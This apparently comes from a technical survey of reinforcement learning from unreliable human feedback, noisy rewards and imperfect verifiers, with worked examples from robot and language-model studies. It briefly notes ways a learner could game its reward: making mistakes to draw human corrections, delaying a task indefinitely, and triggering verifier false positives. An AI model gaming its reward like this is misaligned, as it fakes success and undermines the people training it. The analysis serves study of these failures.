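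REPaIR's advantage looks smaller across all 60 comparisons for each method. It won 25 and lost 17 with control sharing, won 31 and lost 16 with action biasing, and won 37 and lost 12 with Policy Shaping.

Some of the wins were also easy, because five of the ten Policy Shaping settings were below 0.5, where the learner treats "right" as evidence against an action. Few designers would choose such a setting for a critic they expected to be useful, and beating Policy Shaping at those settings when the feedback is perfect proves little. These settings probably also explain the four losses when all the feedback was wrong, because a learner that reverses every label then gets perfect guidance.

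REPaIR's clearest advantage came when 40% of states had correct feedback. No fixed setting can handle such a critic well, because the critic should be trusted in only some states. But REPaIR did not beat ordinary Q-learning at that level, so the learner would have done about as well by ignoring the critic. It beat Q-learning only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, or 80% with control sharing.

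When the feedback was perfect, REPaIR did worse than half of the settings for control sharing and six of the ten for action biasing. This happened because most good moves early in training belong to episodes that end badly, so the filter discards or reverses correct praise when the learner needs it most. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that the gains with imperfect feedback make up for this loss. Whether they do depends on how often a designer expects to have a nearly perfect critic.

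### The test on the robot arm

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compared three versions of Policy Shaping on the real arm in the cup task, with the camera providing the feedback. They ran each version five times and measured the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the total reward over the 40 episodes.

| Method | Average area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Policy Shaping with REPaIR | 1788.3 |
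| Policy Shaping, trust setting 0.8 | 1680.2 |
| Policy Shaping, trust setting 0.2 | 1026.7 |

The methods ranked in the hoped-for order, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.44). REPaIR led the second-best method by 108 points. A successful grasp adds 110 points more to an episode's return than a failed one, so REPaIR's lead amounts to about one more successful grasp in 40 episodes.

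The version with a trust setting of 0.2 treated "right" from the camera as "probably wrong", which makes it a weak comparison when the camera has a clear view of most squares. The experiment had no version without feedback, so it can't show whether the camera helped. It does show that a physical robot can learn the task with REPaIR running.

### What the return of a whole episode can hide

Every move in an episode gets the same return, even a bad move. Suppose the gripper starts three squares from the cup. A direct trip returns 97, and a trip that starts with a move the wrong way and has to come back still returns 95. With −26 as the worst return, the wrong move has an $x$ of 121/123, or 0.98. Every threshold in the paper would keep a false "right" label on that move, while a correct "wrong" label would be discarded under the robot thresholds and reversed under the simulation thresholds.

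The reward subtracts 1 for each wasted move and adds 100 for a success, so returns clearly separate success from failure but hardly distinguish a good route from a slightly worse one. Under the thresholds used on the robot, a trip with six wasted moves still counts as good. REPaIR can therefore detect a critic that leads the robot away from the cup, but not one that recommends detours.

Before the first success, the returns can be misleading, because every episode so far has failed and the quickest failures have the highest returns. If the robot's best episode consisted of moving away from the cup once and then failing a grasp, with a return of −11, then $x$ for that move is 1. REPaIR therefore changes the camera's correct "wrong" to "right", even with the cautious thresholds used on the robot. The error disappears once the robot has succeeded and makes the move again, but feedback is most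 valuable before that first success.

Luck causes a different kind of error. A stored maximum never falls, so one lucky episode is enough to make an action look good for the rest of training. An action that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and after that, its stored return is the same as that of an action that nearly always works. Bad luck does less harm, because the next good episode replaces the low value. It matters mainly when the robot abandons an action after one or two tries. The simulated sorting task was deterministic (an action in a given state always had the same effect), so it did not test how well the method handles luck.

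The designer also has to choose the thresholds. Control sharing used 0.05 and 0.85, action biasing used 0.0 and 0.95, and Policy Shaping used both the action-biasing pair and the much lower pair from the simulation. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that the thresholds depend on the task and the learning method but not on the critic's accuracy. This is an advantage because a designer can tune them in a simulator without knowing how often the camera will fail. But they give no results for other thresholds, so it isn't clear how much a poor choice would hurt learning.

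Like Advise, REPaIR needs the robot to return to the same states, which a freely moving arm rarely does. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues leave continuous states and the sharing of trust between similar states to future work.

A more basic objection is that the method is circular, since the returns become informative only once the robot has learned much of the task. REPaIR can still help somewhat, because Q-learning is slow to learn from a success, while REPaIR lets the robot correct the labels along a whole route after just one. But a robot could also favour the moves from its best episodes without any critic. The researchers didn't test such a learner, so part of REPaIR's benefit may come from remembering good episodes rather than from the feedback.

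*Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2023) takes a different approach, called CLEAR, which uses predictions of the learning curve, meaning how the return changes from one episode to the next. A prediction provides a standard suited to the stage of training. A return of 40 is a good sign if the robot would normally have reached 10 by then, but a bad sign if it would normally have reached 90.

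### Checking advice in the same way

Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted REPaIR's check for advice instead of feedback, and added two other signs of bad advice. Their method, LUNAA, calculates three numbers between 0 and 1 for each piece of advice in each state:

- the scaled best return that followed the advice, as in REPaIR;
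- the consistency of the advice, which is 0 if the person recommended this action half the time or less, and rises to 1 if they always did;
- signs of confidence in the person's behaviour, such as a quick response.

The robot's trust in the advice equals the lowest of the three values, so one low value is enough to reduce it. The robot's confidence in its own policy also rises over time, which reduces the influence of all advice.

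They first tested the method on a simulated grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 100 at each fire. The adviser was right everywhere except in one square. When its advice there was wrong in a different way each time, the returns and the consistency check were enough for the robot to learn faster than it did alone or with trust that simply faded over time.

When the adviser recommended the same wrong move every time, both checks failed. The robot did no better than with fading trust, and it learned more slowly than with no adviser. The consistency check can't detect this error because the advice is consistent. The return check works only if the robot has found something better, and a robot that follows the advice seldom tries anything else. Feedback has an advantage over advice here because it leaves the robot free to choose its next action.

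Adding simulated signs of confidence solved the problem as long as they were reliable. When these signs were wrong 5% of the time, the robot learned faster than with any of the alternatives. When half of the wrong advice seemed confident, it learned more slowly than a robot learning on its own.

Scherf and colleagues then had 28 people advise a robot arm on sorting objects into boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which only the robot could measure. In the first part, the objects and boxes had matching colours unrelated to weight. People gave good advice about reaching and grasping, but were often wrong about the box. Using the recorded advice, the robot learned faster with the return and consistency checks than with fading trust.

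Response times were only partly useful. In a later part, where people knew that weight mattered, they took a median of 2.6 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.2 seconds for a familiar one. But in the first part, when nobody told them whether the robot had sorted correctly, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice, at 1.6 seconds compared with 1.8. They were following a false rule and had no reason to hesitate. Response time therefore reveals doubt, which often accompanies error, but not confident mistakes, which are also the hardest to detect with the other two checks. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

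In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the agent infers an adviser's reliability with Bayes' rule. It treats the adviser's type as another unknown in its situation and updates its beliefs as it acts. It can also ask for a suggestion, which carries a penalty, when the information seems worth the penalty.

Checking a few suggestions can help show how reliable an adviser is. In a simplified example, suppose an adviser is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 50% of the time. If its first four suggestions are all correct, the probability that it is the better adviser rises to 91%. If one of the four is wrong, the probability is only 54%. A single accuracy rate would still not show that an adviser is excellent everywhere except in one square.

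### Learning from people who take over the controls

Recent work on real robots often uses a third form of help, in which a person takes over the arm for a few seconds. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) decide how much to trust this help separately for each state, though they measure trust differently from REPaIR. They train one network to predict both what a person would do and how much people's actions vary. In one of their tasks, the robot had to pick up a decorative knot and hang it on a small hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements near the hook varied a lot.

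The robot's policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action, $\beta(s)$ is the average human action, and $Q$ is the value the robot has learned from its reward. The weight $\lambda(s)$ is the trust setting. At 0, the robot follows only its reward. At 3, imitation has three-quarters of the total weight. The weight rises while the robot's action differs from the average human action by more than a set tolerance, and falls otherwise. The tolerance is wider where people's actions vary more, so the reward has more influence there.

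After 60 minutes of training, the robot hung the knot in every attempt. The success rate of a robot that only imitated people fell to 40% as it received more flawed corrections. In another task, Zhao and colleagues replaced the adjustable weight with a fixed one of 0.5. The robot learned just as quickly at first, but its performance later dropped as it received more poor corrections.

The robot can calculate variation before it has earned any reward, which avoids REPaIR's circularity. But the method assumes that consistent actions are correct, which Scherf and colleagues' experiments call into question. A person who always grips an object in the same bad place has low variation, so the method would keep the robot close to that mistake.

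Q-OIL, a method by Teegavarapu and colleagues, limits the damage from bad corrections without trying to identify them. It gives the robot a bonus for actions a person took while in control, so that the robot explores similar actions. Q-learning passes value back to earlier actions, so a bonus added in the obvious way would also reward the mistake that made the person take over. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, that mistake would gain almost 0.5 in value, and the robot would learn to make mistakes that bring help.

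Q-OIL therefore keeps two sets of value estimates. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus to the immediate reward, but takes the value of everything that follows from the first set:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The bonus $b$ is zero unless a person was in control. It affects the corrected action but not earlier ones. In simulation, the method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas a version with a single set of estimates failed when the bonus was large.

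Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best rival method never did. In a pouring task, it succeeded in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30% for the best rival. These tests are small and measure the whole method, including a separate imitation term with a small fixed weight. The bonus loses influence as people step in less often, but it would keep its influence if a nervous supervisor never stopped correcting the robot.

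### When the reward is unreliable too

All these methods rely on the reward to correct human mistakes, but on many real robots the reward comes from a classifier applied to camera images. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier with 95% precision on recorded data can still make many errors once training begins. They had a person correct their classifier's outputs with a foot pedal and retrained it whenever new corrections came in, so the reward itself depended on human feedback.

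A false success would be particularly damaging for REPaIR, because its stored maximum never falls. If a classifier labels 1% of failures as successes, a robot that fails 40 times has a 33% chance of receiving at least one false success. Every label from that episode would then be given as much trust as one from a real success.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, do not assume that either the reward or the feedback is correct. Their learner has a proxy reward that only roughly describes the task, and a person or program reviews short recordings and can suggest better actions. Their method, ICoPro, first adjusts the learner's values so that each suggested action scores higher than the alternatives by a set margin. It then trains on the proxy reward while still enforcing that margin.

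They tested it on Atari games, with simulated labellers who corrected at most 1% of actions. The proxy reward recorded only whether the score had gone up or down, and the true measure of success was the score itself. The table shows four of the games. For corrections alone, it gives the better of two imitation methods.

| Game | Reward alone | Corrections alone | Both | The labeller's own score |
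|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

Two flawed sources were usually better than one, and in Seaquest the learner outperformed its teacher. In Alien, adding the reward did not improve on the best imitation method. When Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the corrections with random actions, the method still performed well as long as fewer than 25% were random.

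They also tried it with real people in a simulated driving task. The proxy reward only penalised crashes, so it gave the car no reason to drive fast. With 500 human corrections, the car learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of episodes. A car that only imitated the same corrections was slower and crashed in 41%.

This success does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues assume that the two sources fail in different situations, so that each can make up for the other's mistakes. They have no theory of when this holds, and leave that to future work. Their method also doesn't identify which source is wrong when the two disagree. It weights them equally by default, and a designer who suspects one has to change the weights by hand.

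The assumption would be risky for a robot whose critic and reward can fail for the same reason. For example, if a cloth falls over the cup, the camera may misjudge where the cup is. The cloth may also keep the gripper's fingers from closing fully, which would register as a successful grasp. The feedback and the reward would then agree even though both were wrong.

A small number of labels known to be correct can replace a trusted reward. *CleanRM* (2026) applies this idea to language models trained on human or automatic judgements. It criticises older methods for assuming the same error rate everywhere, since people agree far more about clear instructions than vague ones. For the cup task, an engineer could check whether the camera is right in a few squares, including some where the arm blocks the view. These checks would be available before the robot's first success, but someone would have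 to know which squares to choose.

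## Can repeated readings or several sources reveal the error rate?

A robot can measure the error rate of its feedback without a trusted reward or labels known to be correct, provided the errors vary from one reading or teacher to the next. It can repeat an action to see whether the sensor gives the same reading, or it can compare several teachers.

### Repeating an action

Suppose a robot grasps ten times over the cup, and its sensor reports seven successes and three failures. The robot then grasps ten times over an empty square, and the sensor reports one success and nine failures. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, some of these readings must be wrong. Wang and colleagues take the most common reading for each state and action as the true reward and count the others as errors. This gives a false negative rate $e_+$ of 0.3 and a false positive rate $e_-$ of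 0.1.

Their program at first treats every reward as correct. Once it has enough readings for all state-action pairs, it takes a vote among the readings for each pair and pools the counts into one estimate of each error rate. It keeps updating the estimates and discards old readings, so it can track changes in the sensor. In a small simulated task, the researchers changed the error rates three times in 70,000 steps, and the program adjusted each time.

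The majority vote underestimates the error rate when there are few readings, because the minority can never be more than half of them. The table shows this for a sensor that is wrong 30% of the time in both directions.

| Readings per pair | Pairs where the majority is wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 22% | 21% |
| 9 | 10% | 28% |

In the cup task, the robot almost never repeats a failed grasp, so for most grasps it would have just one reading and no second one to compare it with. If its 640 actions were spread evenly over the 80 pairs, it would have eight readings for each pair.

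The method also needs true rewards that don't vary. A grasp that works 70% of the time, judged by a perfect sensor, produces the same readings as a grasp that always works, judged by a sensor that misses 30% of successes. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate error rates only for tasks with deterministic rewards. Errors that repeat are a worse problem. If the arm hides the cup and the camera returns "wrong" in all ten readings, the method takes the majority vote, "wrong", as the truth and estimates an error rate of zero for that move.

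### Correcting the reward

Once the program has the error rates, it replaces each observed reward with a corrected one. For rewards of 1 and 0, the replacements are

$$1 \rightarrow \frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad 0 \rightarrow \frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

With $e_+ = 0.3$ and $e_- = 0.1$, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. The sensor reports a true success as 1 in 70% of cases and a true failure as 1 in 10%, so the averages are

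$$0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 1, \qquad 0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0$$

Individual rewards are still wrong, but on average they match the true ones. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these rewards converges to the best policy if the error rates are right.

The correction does not reduce the number of tries a robot needs, because it multiplies both the difference between two actions' averages and the random fluctuations by the same factor, $1/J$. If the sensor were wrong 45% of the time in both directions, the corrected rewards would be 5.5 and −4.5, and single readings would change the robot's estimates sharply.

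The correction does remove the constant $e_-$, which can give the robot more reward for delaying the end of a task than for finishing it. If the estimate of $e_-$ is good, a step spent waiting earns nothing on average after the correction. But if the program estimated $e_-$ at 0.05 when its true value was 0.1, each step of waiting would still earn about 0.08, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the robot would do better by never finishing.

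The correction also cannot help with the camera that hides 40% of successful side grasps. It applies the same formula to every action, so it doesn't change which action has the higher average. The side grasp's observed average of 0.54 becomes 0.71, while the average for grasping from above, which is the worse action, goes from 0.60 to 0.79.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Few screens in these games ever repeat exactly, so the program treated neighbouring frames as the same state. The paper reports that correction with estimated rates raised average scores by 84.6% at a noise level of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. These are the scores at 30%:

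| Game | Uncorrected | Corrected, estimated rates | Corrected, true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,543 | 1,669 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,094 | 4,220 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 2,589 | 4,172 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,109 | 1,591 | 1,470 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 262 | 728 |

About 70% of the total gain from correcting with estimated error rates came from Carnival. Performance did not improve on Phoenix and got worse on Seaquest. Correcting with the true rates helped in all five games, so poor estimates probably explain these two results, although each setting had only three training runs.

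### Measuring the checkers of language models

Researchers have since adapted this correction to language models, where the main difficulty is again obtaining the rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* measures them on a labelled sample. Its researchers set aside 20% of a collection of school mathematics problems, about 1,494 questions, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. They then counted how often a reward model misjudged each kind of answer. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. A reward model for programming accepted 53% of the wrong programs.

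Altered numbers may be easier to spot than a language model's own mistakes, so false positive rates in real training could be higher than these. Even with about 750 answers of each kind, the paper's guarantee is only that the estimate of AceMath's $J$ is within about 18% of the true value.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction. Suppose a checker accepts one of four answers, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the accepted answer a score of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. If the corrected rewards are 1.5 for the accepted answer and −0.17 for each of the others, the score is 1.25/0.722, also 1.73. The researchers therefore used a version of GRPO without the division, or divided by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary.

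Without the division, correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, from 52.5% to 59.2% when AceMath supplied the rewards. The other gains were 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 in programming. Subtracting the average removes any constant, so in this version the correction only multiplies every reward by $1/J$, or about 1.7 for AceMath. This makes the rewards stronger relative to the KL penalty, which otherwise keeps a model trained with a noisy checker closer to its original behaviour. Lowering the penalty by the same factor should have a similar effect.

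The evidence for the version with the division is weaker. In one comparison, the researchers corrected the rewards but kept the usual division. Their argument implies that this correction should change nothing, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one of the two reward models. If chance can produce a difference that large, it may also explain part of the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points.

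*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the false negative rate during training. A small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. For example, the checker might accept 400 of 1,000 answers. If the small model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected answers and finds 10 correct, about 100 of the 600 are probably correct. Assuming that the accepted answers are right and the small model makes no mistakes, there are about 500 correct answers in total, and the false negative rate is 100/500, or 20%.

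One of the paper's two corrections needs only the false negative rate, and a simple example shows how this can work. Suppose the rate is 20% and training gives accepted answers a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers a weight of −0.8. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers average $-(0.8-e_-)$, where $e_-$ is the false positive rate. Training therefore discourages wrong answers relative to correct ones whenever the false positive rate is below 80%, and that rate affects only how strongly it does so.

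Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's errors depended on the format of the answer. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed on the wrong answer keys studied by Zhu and Kang, even when it was given the true error rate, because an average rate does not show which answers the key gets wrong. Xu and colleagues use a small model differently, to overturn individual rejections. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and can correct repeated errors if the small model does not make them too. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either kind of rate correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

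### Learning how accurate each teacher is

People can also differ in how often they are wrong. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to several teachers and had the robot estimate the accuracy of each one. Their method is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The robot first uses its current estimate of a teacher's accuracy to work out how likely each action is to be the best. It then uses those probabilities to update the accuracy:

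$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + P_0 h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels the teacher has given an action, $P_1$ is the probability that the action is good, and $P_0 = 1 - P_1$. Suppose a teacher has labelled an action "right" eight times and "wrong" twice, and the robot is 90% sure that the action is good. If it is good, eight labels are correct, and otherwise two are. The updated accuracy is

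$$C = \frac{0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2}{10} = 0.74$$

With this higher accuracy, the labels become evidence that the action is good, so the robot's belief rises above 99.9%. The next update gives $C = 0.80$.

The calculation starts from $C = 0.5$, which gives the labels no weight, so the first belief comes entirely from what the robot has learned from the environment's reward. The table shows how much the result depends on this belief. Every row uses the same labels, and the robot has only two possible actions, one of them unlabelled.

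| Initial belief that the action is good | $C$ after one update | Final $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The labels fit a good teacher and a bad one equally well, so the robot has to use the reward to tell them apart. If the reward were misleading about the action, the robot would treat a good teacher as usually wrong and start reversing that teacher's labels.

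The robot's inexperience can have the same effect. Before it has learned anything, a robot might give each of five actions a 20% chance of being the best. The first update would then put the teacher's accuracy at 0.32. Yamagata and colleagues limit this problem by averaging the estimates over many states and giving little weight to states that have few labels or whose table entries are still close to zero.

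A test of the method used the small version of Pac-Man and eight simulated teachers, whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher gave feedback on 20% of actions. Over 2,000 episodes, the estimates of all eight accuracies converged to the true values, and the program learned faster than it did without teachers or with every teacher's accuracy fixed at 0.8.

In tests with one teacher, a teacher who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80%, because the program learned to reverse the first teacher's labels. When the researchers fixed the assumed accuracy at 80%, teachers whose actual accuracy was far from that severely harmed learning.

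The eight teachers were right only 55% of the time on average, but their feedback is much more useful if each teacher's accuracy is known. Suppose each teacher labels a good action once. With the correct accuracies, a typical set of labels multiplies the odds that the action is good by about 70. If the program uses an accuracy of 80% for every teacher, the same labels multiply the odds by only about 3.

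Yamagata and colleagues' method learns a single accuracy for each teacher, so it cannot detect a teacher who is reliable everywhere except near the arm's joint limits. They leave this problem to future work. They also multiply the teachers' evidence, which is correct only if the teachers make mistakes independently.

### What agreement shows

Independent teachers can reveal their error rates even without a reward. Suppose two teachers are each right with probability $c$, whether the action is good or bad. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they give the same label with probability

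$$A = c^2 + (1-c)^2$$

If the two teachers agree on 68% of actions, their shared accuracy $c$ must be either 0.8 or 0.2. If we assume that they are right more often than not, $c$ is 0.8. With three teachers, the robot can compare each pair and work out each teacher's accuracy, even if all three differ. Statisticians have used methods like this since the 1970s to estimate how often people make mistakes when they label the same items.

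Independent errors also make voting worthwhile. If three sources are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The vote is therefore right about 90% of the time. But if three programs share one camera, and its view is blocked for 20% of verdicts, they are all wrong together and the vote is right only 80% of the time. A third source with its own camera doesn't help if the other two share one, because those two always outvote it.

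Shared errors also make the estimated error rate unreliable. Three programs that always agree would have an estimated accuracy of 100%, even if they were wrong in one case out of five. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that estimates based on agreement usually assume independent errors and fail when sources share them.

### Models that make the same mistakes

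Several vision-language models could replace several human teachers, especially if the models come from different companies. But tests on language models suggest that this would help less than expected from the number of models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. There were 1,000 pairs, and the majority label of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

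$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty between pairs explained only 7% of the shortfall.

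More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. The best single model did about as well as the full panel on these sentences and better on two similar datasets, but a designer would need correct labels to find out which model was best.

Newer tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

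Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness as taking repeated readings from one camera. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities many times. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, so averaging more answers brought the result closer to this average but not to the truth. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of roughly 0.65 after allowing for extreme cases.

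It is less clear which models a designer should combine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. The study of small models found no clear difference between models from the same family and others. If accurate models tend to share mistakes, choosing the most accurate ones may leave a robot with little independent evidence.

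These experiments used text, so the exact correlations may not apply to robots. A robot's designer can also combine sources that fail for different reasons. A cloth over the cup might mislead every vision-language model given the picture, but a scale under the cup would still show whether the robot had lifted it.

### Seeing the same thing from different places

Sources do not have to be independent if the number of faulty ones is limited. Everitt and colleagues showed this for what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, in which a robot can observe the reward of a state without being in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the household robot can observe the reward for standing in the shower only from the shower, where its sensor is faulty. If it could also observe that reward from the kitchen or the hall, it could discover the error.

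Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt, but being in one can distort everything the robot observes from there. If the robot can observe a state's reward from more than $2q$ states, the majority of readings must be correct, because at most $q$ are false and more than $q$ are true. This holds even if all the false readings agree. One reading from a state that the designers know is not corrupt would also be enough. If every state meets at least one of these conditions, the robot can learn all the true rewards in finite time, and its average loss per step eventually falls to zero.

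The advantage appears even with two states, at most one of them corrupt. Suppose the robot observes from each state that the first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. These rewards must be correct, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt. A robot that observes each reward only from the state itself would also read 0 and 1, but it could not rule out that both rewards are really 0, or that both are really 1.

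The cup task could use the same idea. If the cup stays still, the camera can estimate its position with the gripper over each of the 16 squares. In early tests, the gripper fully or partly hid the cup from the camera when it was over six of the squares. Even if those six readings all gave the same wrong position, the other ten would be the majority. The robot could then store the cup's position and use it to give itself correct feedback while the view was blocked.

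This works only if the designer can set a limit on the number of corrupt states. Without one, the no-free-lunch theorem still applies, because correct readings can look the same as consistently false ones. Everitt and colleagues consider such a limit a natural assumption for sensor faults that depend on where the robot is. They suggest treating human misjudgements differently, because a teacher who misunderstands the task may be wrong about a state wherever the robot observes it from.

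A designer can also find a source's errors by knowing how its answers should be related. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested mathematics checkers by rewriting answers without changing their meaning. A checker that accepts an answer should accept every equivalent version, so each rejection is an error, and nobody has to confirm it by hand. This method finds errors that a checker would make every time, which repeating the original answer would miss. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such rewrites.

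The robot can check the cup camera in a similar way, without knowing where the cup is. If moving from one square to its neighbour brings the gripper closer to the cup, moving back must take it further away, so exactly one of the two moves should receive "right". Suppose the camera loses the cup over a two-by-two block of squares in one corner and returns "wrong" for every move into, out of or within that block. Eight of the grid's 24 pairs of neighbouring squares would then receive "wrong" in both directions. One verdict in each of these pairs must be false, so 8 of the 48 possible moves, or 17%, would receive false verdicts.

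A camera that has drifted would pass this test. If its software places the cup one column too far left, every pair of moves still receives one "right" and one "wrong", and the estimated position is the same from all 16 squares. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* describes the same limit for language models, where shared errors that are internally consistent produce no contradictions to detect.
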